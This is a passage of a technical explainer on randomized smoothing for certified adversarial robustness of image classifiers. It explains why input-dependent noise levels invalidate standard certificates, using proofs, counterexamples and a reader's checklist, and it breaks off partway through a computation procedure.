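# Randomized smoothing with a different noise level for each input: why certificates fail and how to repair them

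## Randomized smoothing with one noise level, and the reasons to vary it

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, into one whose predictions have a mathematical guarantee of robustness. It runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. It then uses the share of copies that received that label to compute a distance within which no change to the input alters the prediction. The standard method adds the same amount of noise to every input. Around 2020, several groups began to choose the amount separately for each input, hoping for larger guaranteed distances, but Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that most of the resulting guarantees had no valid proof. The problem lies in one step of the standard argument, which is explained next.

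### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker makes to an input x so that a classifier labels x + δ differently from x. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to see. Researchers have proposed many defences that worked against the attacks known at the time, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certificate is meant to avoid this problem by proving, for one input, that no perturbation smaller than a stated size, called the certified radius, changes the prediction. Here the radius is a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 1.0 is large enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, a hundred pixels by 25 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

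Call the ordinary classifier f the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often gives when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) state that σ "does not change with the input x". They proved the best possible guarantee for this construction, after two earlier groups had proved weaker ones.

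Let p_A be the probability that f returns the winning class under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice people set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Nothing in the theorem depends on what f is. It can be a network of any size and architecture, which is why smoothing was in 2019 the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in a thousand classes.

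### Why the theorem holds

In the two-class case, we know only that f returns class A with probability p_A when the noise is centred on x. The attacker moves the centre to x + δ. Many base classifiers fit the measured p_A, and the guarantee has to cover all of them, including the worst-case classifier, which gives class A the lowest probability at the new centre.

To hurt class A as much as possible, this classifier should give the other label to the points that are much more likely under the new Gaussian than under the old one. (The formal version is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing.) The ratio of the two densities at a point z is

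exp( (‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x − δ‖²) / 2σ² ).

Expanding the two squares cancels the ‖z‖² terms, leaving an expression that depends on z only through δᵀz. The points where the ratio exceeds a threshold therefore fill a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The ‖z‖² terms cancel only because σ is the same at both points. With a different σ at x + δ, they would have different weights and the boundary would be curved. Súkeník and colleagues note that the worst case is a half-space only when the two noise levels are equal.

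The remaining calculation is one-dimensional. A half-space that has probability p_A under noise centred at x has its boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre by ‖δ‖ directly towards that boundary lowers the probability of class A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This probability is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The same argument shows that the formula cannot be improved without more information about f. For any perturbation longer than R, the half-space is a base classifier that fits the measured probabilities and whose smoothed prediction changes. A particular network may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version makes the same prediction everywhere, even though the radius certified by the formula can be made arbitrarily small.

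Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and independently Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, gave a second proof. They showed that if p(x) is the probability of a fixed class when the noise is centred at x, then σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. For class A, this value starts at σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and A keeps its majority while the value is above zero, so an attacker has to move the input by at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With several classes, the winner's value falls and the runner-up's rises at most at this rate, so the two cannot meet before the distance R in the general formula.

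Transforming the probability by Φ⁻¹ gives a much stronger guarantee. Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of the plain probability, by √(2/π) at σ = 1. Under that bound alone, the input must move at least 0.61 for the probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.5, whereas the bound on the transformed probability raises this minimum distance to 2.33.

This proof also assumes equal noise, though less visibly. The slope bound applies to a single function of x, computed with one σ. If σ is different at x + δ, the probability there is a value of a different function, so the bound does not relate it to the probability at x. Both proofs require σ to be the same only at the two points being compared, not over the whole input space.

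### Computing a certificate from samples

For a neural network nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so one estimates it. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY goes as follows.

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies of x (they used 100), run f on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
2. Draw a much larger fresh batch of n copies (they used 100,000) and count the number k that f assigns to that class. The batch has to be fresh, because reusing the first one would favour whichever class had been lucky in it.
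3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A with the Clopper-Pearson method. The bound is the value of p_A at which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α, the permitted error. In the form that Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give, it is the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

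Suppose σ = 0.5 and f gives the winning class to 99,100 of 100,000 copies. With α = 0.001 the lower bound is about 0.99, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16. This agrees with the half-space worst case. At distance 1.0 the probability of the winning class is Φ(2.33 − 2.0), or about 0.63, and at distance 1.2 it is about 0.47, which is no longer a majority.

The guarantee is statistical. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning too large a radius for each input, so a test set of 10,000 images could have up to ten false certificates on average. The guarantee covers g, the ideal majority vote, which a deployed system can only estimate by sampling. An attacker who stays inside the radius cannot change the majority but can push the vote close to an even split, and a system that tests for a clear winner will then often abstain.

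Certification is slow. In 2019 it took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. According to Lin and colleagues, it still usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input.

### The ceiling on the radius

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. R therefore cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(0.99993), or about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. This limit is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.9 for σ = 0.5 and 3.8 for σ = 1.0.

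More samples help very little. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. This is because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1, so tiny differences in p_A change the radius a lot. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that the gain in radius per unit of p_A exceeds 1000σ there.

The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. As that size increases, certified accuracy declines gradually, then drops straight to zero at the ceiling. Súkeník and colleagues call these drops "certified accuracy waterfalls". They are caused by sampling, not by the classifier. For a point at distance 1 from a flat decision boundary, the true robust radius is 1 for every σ, and the formula would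 return 1 if the probabilities were exact. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 0.38 for σ = 0.1.

### What a larger noise level costs

Using a large σ for every input lowers accuracy, because noise destroys content that f needs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any attack was 77% at σ = 0.25, 66% at σ = 0.5 and 47% at σ = 1.0, even though each base classifier was trained on images with that same level of noise.

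Some of this loss comes from the procedure. It sets p_B to 1 − p_A, so it abstains whenever the winning class has less than half of the vote, even if that class is well ahead of every rival. In Súkeník and colleagues' breakdown of Cohen and colleagues' evaluation, raising σ from 0.12 to 1.0 increased wrong answers from 14.8% to 23.8% and abstentions from 3.8% to 29%. Estimating p_B separately would recover part of the accuracy, but it would not correct the wrong answers.

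Those errors affect some classes more than others. If f has a flat decision boundary, smoothing leaves the boundary where it was. If a class occupies a bounded region, a large enough σ moves most noisy copies outside it, and the region shrinks and eventually vanishes. By a theorem of Mohapatra and colleagues, which Súkeník and colleagues restate, a class whose only region fits inside a ball of radius ρ disappears at the latest when σ reaches ρ√(K/d), where K is the number of classes and d the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has K = 10 and d = 3,072, so a region inside a ball of radius 10 vanishes by σ = 0.57. Noise at that level is small per pixel, but its typical length in 3,072 dimensions is over 30. In Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on cats, the worst class, fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1.0, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1.0. For a classifier that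 sorts people into categories, such a gap would be a question of fairness as well as accuracy.

### The trade-off in recent figures

Base classifiers have improved a great deal since 2019, and the trade-off is still there. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certified CIFAR-10 with a classifier that first passes each noisy image through a diffusion model, a generative network that here serves to remove the noise. They used 10,000 samples per image, which lowers the ceiling to about 3.2σ. With one fixed σ for all images, the certified accuracies in per cent were:

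| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 28.58 | 0.00 |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 19.34 | 4.89 |

The noise level that labels the most images correctly certifies none of them at radius 1.0, and using 100,000 samples would not have changed that. Raising σ to 0.5 certifies 28.58% of images at radius 1.0 but lowers plain accuracy by 13 points. Raising σ further to 1.0 lowers plain accuracy by another 25 points and helps only at radii that σ = 0.5 cannot certify.

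The trade-off is easy to miss in published results, because authors often report, for each radius, whichever σ does best there. Cohen and colleagues' summary for ImageNet lists certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. No single classifier achieves all three, since they come from separate classifiers with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 and plain accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%. Salman and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 from 22% to 38% by training the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed one, but they too took the best model at each radius and observed the same conflict between small and large σ.

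A single σ looks wasteful because f stays accurate under more noise on some images than on others. Suppose f is right on one image 99.99% of the time at all three noise levels. The radius is 0.93 at σ = 0.25 and 3.72 at σ = 1.0, so the largest σ is best for this image. Suppose that on another image p_A is 0.99 at σ = 0.25, 0.7 at σ = 0.5 and 0.4 at σ = 1.0. The radii at the first two levels are 0.58 and 0.26, and at σ = 1.0 the procedure abstains, so the smallest σ is best. Any single σ therefore gives at least one of the two images a smaller radius than it could have, or no certificate at all. Sun, Mao and Vechev found that real images also vary in this way. They computed the σ that maximizes the certified radius for each CIFAR-10 test image, with the classifier held fixed, and the best value differed widely across the test set.

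Súkeník and colleagues make the same argument geometrically. Noise should be low near a decision boundary, so that g keeps the detail of f, and high far from it, to raise the ceiling on the certified radius. They tested this on a two-dimensional data set with one class in a narrow wedge, letting σ vary around an average of 0.6. This corrected some points near the boundary that a constant σ = 0.6 misclassified, and it removed the waterfall. They concede that their rule for choosing σ suits the geometry of this toy problem much better than that of images.

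Searching for the σ that gives each image its largest radius, and reporting that radius, can invalidate the half-space proof. The attacker's point x + δ is also an input, so the same search run there may return a different σ, and then the squares in the proof no longer cancel.

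## Testing whether a per-input certificate is valid

A certificate can be mathematically correct but not apply to the system in use. Detecting this requires comparing two classifiers that agree at the certified input but may differ everywhere else.

### Searching for the best noise level at each input

In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues look for the σ that gives each input its largest radius. Their base classifier outputs a probability for every class, and they average these probabilities over the noise instead of counting votes. The radius formula is the same either way. The procedure for an input x has five steps.

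1. Start from the σ of the training run (0.12, 0.25 or 0.5 on CIFAR-10).
2. Draw a standard Gaussian vector ε̂ and run f on x + σε̂. By default the search draws only one such vector per step.
3. Compute the radius from the two highest class probabilities, and its derivative with respect to σ. Because the random draw ε̂ does not itself depend on σ, the derivative is less erratic than it would otherwise be.
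4. Change σ by 0.0001 times the derivative, so that the radius grows. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a chosen number of times.
5. Certify x with the final σ by the standard procedure, on fresh samples.

The method works on existing networks without retraining, and the gains looked large. For networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% at radius 0.5 and from 20.2% to 27.6% at radius 1.0, while plain accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.2%. About 1.2% of images received a correct label with a certified radius of at least 2.0. The largest fixed noise level in the comparison, σ = 0.5, can certify radii only up to 1.9.

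### The fixed-noise classifier and the deployed classifier

Write h(z, s) for the class that f most often returns when noise of level s is added to z. Let x₀ be the input to certify and σ(x₀) the level that the search finds there. Two classifiers are now in play:

- The fixed-noise classifier uses σ(x₀) everywhere. At a point z it returns h(z, σ(x₀)).
- The deployed classifier runs the search again on whatever it receives. At z it returns h(z, σ(z)).

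At x₀ itself they are identical, which makes them easy to confuse. The standard theorem gives

h(z, σ(x₀)) = h(x₀, σ(x₀)) for every z closer to x₀ than R.

A user needs a different statement, because the system will process the attacked input with the noise level it computes for that input:

h(z, σ(z)) = h(x₀, σ(x₀)) for every z closer to x₀ than R.

To extend a certificate from h(z, σ(x₀)) to h(z, σ(z)), one has to show that the two are equal throughout the ball. This is trivial if σ is constant there, but if σ varies it needs a separate proof, which the standard formula does not supply. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) notes that a valid certificate needs extra assumptions about how the noise depends on the input. *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*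 (Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson) likewise notes that replacing σ with σ(x) in the standard formula does not give a valid radius.

In the later version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues concede that a point inside the certified ball may get a different σ and a different class, and they add a memory of earlier inputs to prevent conflicts.

The search is also random. Two runs on the same unaltered image can return different values of σ, so σ(x) is not a well-defined function until the designer fixes the random draws. Fixing them makes the deployed classifier repeatable, but it does not make σ equal at neighbouring points.

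### A false certificate in the plane

Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample that needs only two dimensions. Let f return class 1 inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. (The search differentiates f, so strictly the disc should have a very steep edge rather than a sharp one. This barely changes the numbers.)

At x₀ = (50, 0), almost every noisy copy lands outside the disc, so a larger σ gives a larger radius, and the search raises σ for as long as it runs. If it stops at σ = 20, the probability that a noisy copy lands in the disc is about 0.000055, so p_A is about 0.999945, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 3.87 and the radius is 20 × 3.87, or about 77. The origin is only 50 away, so the certificate guarantees class 0 there. Estimating p_A by sampling would not prevent this problem. If 5 of 100,000 copies landed in the disc, the lower confidence bound would still give a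 radius of about 72.

At the origin, the deployed classifier starts its search at σ = 0.25. A Gaussian sample falls within distance 1 of the centre with probability 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)), which is 1 − e⁻⁸, or about 0.9997. Class 1 therefore wins, with a radius of 0.85. A smaller σ would increase this radius towards 1, the true distance to the edge, so the search would not raise σ. The deployed classifier returns class 1 at the origin, although the certificate guaranteed class 0 there.

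| Input | Noise level | Probability of class 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0), certified input | 20 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Origin, fixed-noise classifier | 20 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Origin, deployed classifier | 0.25 | 0.9997 | 1 |

The middle row shows that the theorem is correct. With σ = 20 everywhere, the probability of class 1 is highest at the origin, where it is only 0.0012. The fixed-noise classifier therefore returns class 0 on the whole plane, and a certified radius of 77 is, if anything, too small. The certificate doesn't hold for the classifier in use because that classifier's σ changes with the input.

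Súkeník and colleagues concede that this example is a bit extreme. At Alfarra and colleagues' step size, the search would need tens of thousands of steps to reach σ = 20. But the same disc also produces a false certificate when σ changes by only a factor of two. Suppose σ is 0.5 at (2, 0) and 0.25 at (0.95, 0). At (2, 0), p_A is about 0.985 and the certified radius is 1.09, so the ball reaches just inside the disc and covers (0.95, 0), which is 1.05 away. If σ were also 0.5 at (0.95, 0), class 1 would have a probability of about 0.43 there and the prediction would be class 0, as the theorem requires. With σ = 0.25, the probability of class 1 is about 0.53, and the prediction changes to class 1.

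The disc example also shows problems with the search that are separate from whether its radii are valid. At the origin, class 1 wins only while σ is below 0.85. If the search starts above that, class 0 is already ahead, every increase in σ enlarges the radius, and the classifier ends up mislabelling the centre of the disc with a very large certified radius. The search rightly doesn't use the true label, but this means it can move away from a correct answer. Súkeník and colleagues add that the radius usually has no maximum over σ, because it keeps growing with σ once one class dominates far from the input. The number of search steps then implicitly limits the noise, and the result depends heavily on where the search starts.

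They also found that Alfarra and colleagues cap the estimated probabilities at 0.98 during the search, which the paper does not mention. The cap avoids infinite radii when all copies agree, but it understates the radius at small σ. At the origin, it would push σ up to about 0.36, where the probability of class 1 falls to 0.98, although the true radius is larger at smaller σ.

### Applying the test to three published methods

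*Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2021) fails the test in the same way, because its method does not keep σ the same at x₀ and at the attacked input. According to Súkeník and colleagues, the method replaces gradient ascent with several searches from random starting points. Each search changes σ² in equal steps, estimates the radius from 500 noisy copies at every step, and stops when the radius no longer grows. The method then keeps the σ with the largest estimated radius. σ² can range from 1 to 16 times a base value, so the noise levels of neighbouring inputs could in principle differ by a factor of four. Using 500 copies instead of one makes the estimates steadier, and using several starting points makes a poor local maximum less likely, but neither fixes σ across inputs. Bergstrom and colleagues call the resulting radii invalid for the classifier that the method uses at test time. *Insta-RS*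 was withdrawn by its first author in September 2021.

*ANCER* (Eiras and colleagues, 2021) gives every coordinate its own noise level, so the certified region is an ellipsoid instead of a ball. It searches for the ellipsoid with the largest volume, while requiring it to contain the ball that Alfarra and colleagues' method would certify. The guarantee is sound for a fixed set of noise levels, because dividing each coordinate by its noise level turns the problem into the standard one with σ = 1. But the search runs separately for each input, so the noise at the attacked input can differ from the noise at the original input in shape as well as in size. The theorem therefore certifies only the classifier that uses the original input's noise levels everywhere. Bergstrom and colleagues group *ANCER* with the methods that rely on a memory to handle this change in noise, so the validity of its certificates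 depends on that memory.

*ANCER* can only stretch the noise along the coordinate axes, so rotating the data changes its results. *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification* (Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon, 2022) allows an ellipsoid with axes in any direction and searches over all covariance matrices. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, this certified larger regions than either earlier method at almost all sizes.

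Their paper states unusually clearly what the certificate covers. It describes the result as a separate smoothed network for each input, and requires an attacker to attack the network for the original input x₀. That network is the fixed-noise classifier, so under this rule no adversarial example exists inside the region, and the claim is correct. But a real attacker does not have to follow the rule. When the attacker submits x₀ + δ, the system builds the network for x₀ + δ instead.

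For methods that certify ellipsoids, the published radius may not be the guaranteed ℓ2 radius. Labarbarie and colleagues plot a "proxy radius" based on the volume of the certified region, but an attacker will choose the direction in which the region is thinnest. With two coordinates, noise levels of 0.1 and 1.0, and Φ⁻¹(p_A) = 2, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, while the proxy radius is √(0.1 × 1.0) × 2, or about 0.63. Their printed formula for the ellipsoid also omits the factor ½ in the standard theorem. If the code omitted it too, every axis would be twice as long as it should be when p_B is set to 1 − p_A.

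### Can a system tie the noise to the clean input?

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* that the problem does not arise if the noise is defined correctly. They also use a different noise level for every pixel, and they shift the noise's average. They offer three ways of choosing these values: a fixed spatial pattern with less noise in the middle of the image, one set of values learned for a whole data set, and values that a small neural network computes for each input. Only the third makes the noise depend on the input, so the first two pass the test.

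Hong and colleagues argue that earlier methods went wrong by letting the noise depend on both the input and the perturbation. In their method, the noise depends only on the clean input x and stays the same for every perturbed version of x during certification. Their theorem for this method is true, but the printed proof mistakenly multiplies x itself by the noise levels, when only the noise should be scaled. A correct proof holds σ(x) and the shift fixed, treats f(x + σ(x)z + shift) as a base classifier with input z, and applies the standard theorem at z = 0.

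The theorem again covers only the fixed-noise classifier. Hong and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they write that the method constructs the region conceptually, "rather than actually injecting noise into the perturbed inputs". But a deployed system will receive perturbed inputs and must inject noise into them. Their prediction algorithm takes an input, obtains the noise values and counts votes. In the per-input variant, a network computes those values from the input. If the input is x + δ, the network computes σ(x + δ), and nothing in the algorithm recovers σ(x).

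A system might learn the clean input x, or its noise level σ(x), by some other route. If it had x itself, it could classify x and ignore the attacked copy. If it had stored σ(x) from an earlier certification, it would need a memory and a rule for matching the perturbed input to the original x. The most favourable case is a trusted source, such as a camera, that computes σ(x) and sends it alongside the image, over a channel that the attacker cannot alter. The system would then use σ(x) on the perturbed image, and the certificate would hold. But the same channel could carry a digital signature of the image, which would reveal any tampering directly.

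In standard smoothing, the radius is computed at the clean input x, but the classifier does not depend on x. Someone who receives only x + δ can run the certified classifier on it, because σ is a known constant. The argument that a certificate always belongs to a clean input therefore does not show that a per-input certificate is valid either. Hong and colleagues report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii, but readers should check which of the three variants each figure belongs to before relying on it.

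### What is known about real images

The disc counterexample proves that optimizing σ at each input and applying the standard formula is not sound in general, but it does not prove that any particular certificate on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet is false.

For inputs with as many dimensions as images, theorems by Súkeník and colleagues rule out a certificate of this kind when the noise levels σ at two nearby inputs differ by more than a few per cent. The σ found by Alfarra and colleagues' search depends on the search's starting point, the number and size of its steps, the random draws and the network, and nothing makes it vary slowly from one input to the next. Súkeník and colleagues therefore find it "hard to believe" that σ would stay within the limit everywhere inside a certified ball. They think the same of *Insta-RS*, whose search moves between separate noise levels.

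This is a strong reason not to trust the radii, but it does not prove that any particular certificate is broken. When σ differs too much, some base classifier with the measured p_A changes its answer, but the trained network may be much better behaved. Súkeník and colleagues do not show an image whose certificate the deployed classifier violates.

In all of their experiments, Alfarra and colleagues found no two test images with different predictions and overlapping certified regions. This is weak evidence that their certificates are valid, because the check considers only other test images as possible attacks, while an attacker can use any point in the certified ball, including points that look like the original image with slight noise. Test images are also far apart. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that one could give all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a radius of 4 or 5, regardless of the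 classifier, and probably see no overlap.

A proper test would take an image x₀ with its claimed radius and search the ball of that radius around x₀ for a point z where the whole procedure, including choosing σ again for z, returns another class. The attacker can move z towards a decision boundary, as in an ordinary attack, and can also look for points where the procedure chooses a very different σ. Any success should be confirmed with a large fresh batch of noisy copies of z, to rule out a sampling error or an abstention. One confirmed case would refute the certificate for that image, but a failed attack would be only weak evidence that the certificate is valid.

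### Choosing σ on the samples that bound p_A

A per-input certificate can also be statistically invalid, even for the fixed-noise classifier. The Clopper-Pearson bound fails with probability at most α if σ was chosen before the samples were drawn. A method that computes bounds at several noise levels and reports the largest radius favours levels where the samples happened to overestimate the top class's probability, so its failure probability can exceed α.

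If a method tries 16 noise levels, each with its own batch and α = 0.001, the chance that at least one of the 16 bounds is too high can be as large as 1.6%. On a test set of 10,000 images, that allows about 160 false certificates on average instead of 10.

Using raw estimates instead of lower bounds is much worse. Suppose the true p_A is 0.99 at each of 16 nearly equal noise levels, and is estimated at each level from 500 noisy copies. At any one level there is a 4% chance that at most one copy gets a wrong label, which gives an estimate of at least 0.998 and a radius at least 24% too large. The chance that this happens at one or more of the 16 levels is about 48%, and when it does, the search will pick such a level. Súkeník and colleagues suspect from the text of *Insta-RS* that its evaluation used raw estimates, but they could not confirm this because its code was not available.

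One simple remedy is to choose σ on one set of samples, discard them, and certify with a fresh batch drawn at the chosen level. The other is to keep the bounds from all the levels but divide α by the number of levels. With 16 levels and 100,000 samples at each, this lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.81σ to 3.73σ. The bigger drawback is that it needs 16 full batches of samples.

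Alfarra and colleagues correctly draw 100,000 new samples after the search ends. Labarbarie and colleagues may not have drawn new samples when they ran the same method for comparison. They report trying 15 numbers of search steps, from 100 to 1,500, and saving the σ with the best certified radius. If the radius they reported came from the same samples they used to choose σ, the permitted error rises from 0.1% to as much as 1.5% per image.

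Drawing fresh samples does not fix the soundness problem. In the disc example, the certificate is false for the deployed classifier even if every probability is exact.

### A checklist for reading a paper

The order below puts first the questions that can settle the matter without any experiment.

1. **Write down what the deployed system does with an input z.** Include how it obtains σ. It may use only z, constants fixed in advance, and any state that it stores. If the description mentions "the clean input", ask how the system gets it.
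2. **Find the noise level that the theorem uses at x₀ + δ.** If the paper applies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) with σ = σ(x₀), the theorem uses σ(x₀) there.
3. **Look for the argument that connects the two.** The paper may prove that σ is constant throughout the ball, or use a different theorem that allows σ to change and bounds the effect. It may also rely on stored inputs, in which case the guarantee covers the classifier together with its memory. If there is no such argument, the certificate covers only the fixed-noise classifier.
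4. **Check that the argument's conditions hold for every point in the ball.** Measuring σ at the test images is not enough, because an attacker chooses other points. If the choice of σ is random, check how the system makes it repeatable.
5. **Trace the samples.** The batch that bounds p_A should be drawn after σ is settled. Otherwise the paper has to divide α among all the levels it tried. It should use a lower confidence bound, not a raw average.
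6. **Check what the reported number measures.** For noise that differs between coordinates, the ℓ2 radius depends on the smallest noise level, and a volume-based figure can be much larger. If a table gives the best result at each radius, find out whether one system achieves all of them.
7. **Attack the deployed classifier.** Recompute σ at every candidate point. An attack that succeeds inside the radius, and survives a recount with fresh samples, disproves the certificate. If the attack fails, the answers to the earlier questions still decide whether the certificate is sound.

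## How far the noise may differ between two nearby inputs

Some certificates rest on a theorem that lets σ differ between the original input and the attacked one. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how large that difference can be before certificates based on p_A alone become impossible. The limit is a few per cent on CIFAR-10 and less than one per cent on ImageNet. It is this small because, in many dimensions, the length of a random noise vector reveals σ almost exactly.

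### The length of the noise reveals its level

Let N be the number of dimensions of the input, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The squared length of the noise is a sum of N independent squares and averages σ²N. The random variations in a sum of that many terms largely cancel, so the length stays close to σ√N, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 however large N is.

For CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has length 27.7 ± 0.35, and noise with σ = 0.475 has length 26.3 ± 0.34. The two levels differ by only 5%, yet the typical lengths are about four standard deviations apart.

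Suppose the base classifier returns class A for every point farther than 26.9 from x₀ and class B for every nearer point. At σ = 0.5, about 99% of the noisy copies of x₀ lie beyond 26.9, so p_A is 0.99 and the standard formula gives a radius of 1.16. If σ drops to 0.475, only about 5% of the copies lie beyond 26.9, and the prediction changes to class B with about 95% of the vote, even though the attacker has not moved the input.

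In a low-dimensional space this cannot happen. The table gives the highest probability that class B can reach at x₀ itself when σ falls by 5%, if it had 1% before:

| Dimensions | Highest probability of class B after a 5% fall in σ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 37% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 95% |
| 196,608 (ImageNet at 256 × 256) | over 99.9% |

Súkeník and colleagues compare this to how a statistical test gains power with more data. Each coordinate of the noise is one measurement of σ, so N coordinates determine σ with a relative error of about 1/√(2N). That is 50% in two dimensions, 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 0.16% on ImageNet.

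### The worst-case region is a ball

An attacker will usually move the input as well, and then distance from x₀ is no longer the best way to distinguish the two noise distributions. We can find the best way by following the same steps as in the proof for constant noise.

Write x₁ = x₀ + δ for the attacked input, a for the distance ‖δ‖, and σ₀ and σ₁ for the noise levels at x₀ and x₁. Let q₀ and q₁ be the densities of the noisy copies of the two inputs. All that a certificate uses is that f returns class A for a share p_A of the copies of x₀, which leaves p_B = 1 − p_A for class B. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the worst-case classifier assigns B to every point z where q₁(z)/q₀(z) exceeds some threshold, and the threshold has to give B a probability of exactly p_B around x₀. After taking logarithms, the condition for a point z to belong to B is

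‖z − x₀‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖²/(2σ₁²) ≥ constant.

With unequal noise levels, the ‖z‖² terms no longer cancel, leaving a term with coefficient ½(1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²). The sign of this coefficient determines the shape of B. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the coefficient is negative, so points far away in any direction fail the condition and B is a ball. If σ₁ is larger, points far away satisfy the condition and B is everything outside a ball. This is Theorem 2.2 of Súkeník and colleagues. Intuitively, less noise means shorter noise vectors, so if σ₁ is smaller, the worst-case classifier puts B where the short vectors land.

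Completing the square gives the centre of the ball, which in both cases is

x₀ + σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²) · δ.

The centre lies on the line through the two inputs. It is beyond x₁ when σ₁ < σ₀, but when σ₁ > σ₀ the factor is negative, so the centre is on the side of x₀ away from x₁. As σ₁ approaches σ₀, the centre moves off to infinity and the surface of the ball approaches the plane used in the standard proof.

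On CIFAR-10 with σ₀ = 0.5, σ₁ = 0.475, a = 1 and p_A = 0.99, the factor is 0.25/0.024375, or 10.3, so the centre of the ball is 10.3 from x₀ and 9.3 from x₁. A radius of 28.7 gives B a probability of 1% around x₀. Since x₀ lies deep inside the ball, the worst-case classifier labels the unaltered image B, but the noise vectors are so long that 99% of noisy copies of x₀ land outside the ball.

The printed formula for the radius when σ₁ > σ₀ contains a sign error. The coefficient of ‖δ‖² should be σ₀²σ₁²/(σ₁² − σ₀²)², as in the other case. This does not affect the test below, which determines the radius from p_A.

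### The probability of the ball and the 0.5 test

The probability of a half-space takes one evaluation of Φ. The probability of an off-centre ball has no such closed form, but a standard distribution, the non-central chi-squared, gives it. This is the distribution of the squared length of an N-dimensional Gaussian vector with unit noise on each coordinate and a nonzero mean. Its non-centrality λ is the squared length of the mean. Let F(λ, t) be the probability that the vector's squared length is at most t, and let Q(λ, p) be the p-quantile, the value of t at which F(λ, t) = p.

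If we divide all distances by the noise level, we can compute the probability of any ball as a value of F (Theorem 2.3). The test for a pair of inputs with σ₁ < σ₀ then has four steps.

1. Compute the non-centrality seen from x₀, λ₀ = σ₀²a²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)². This is the squared distance from x₀ to the centre, in units of σ₀.
2. Find the size of the ball from p_A. Its squared radius, in units of σ₀, is Q(λ₀, 1 − p_A).
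3. Compute the non-centrality seen from x₁, λ₁ = σ₁²a²/(σ₀² − σ₁²)², and convert the squared radius to units of σ₁ by multiplying it by σ₀²/σ₁².
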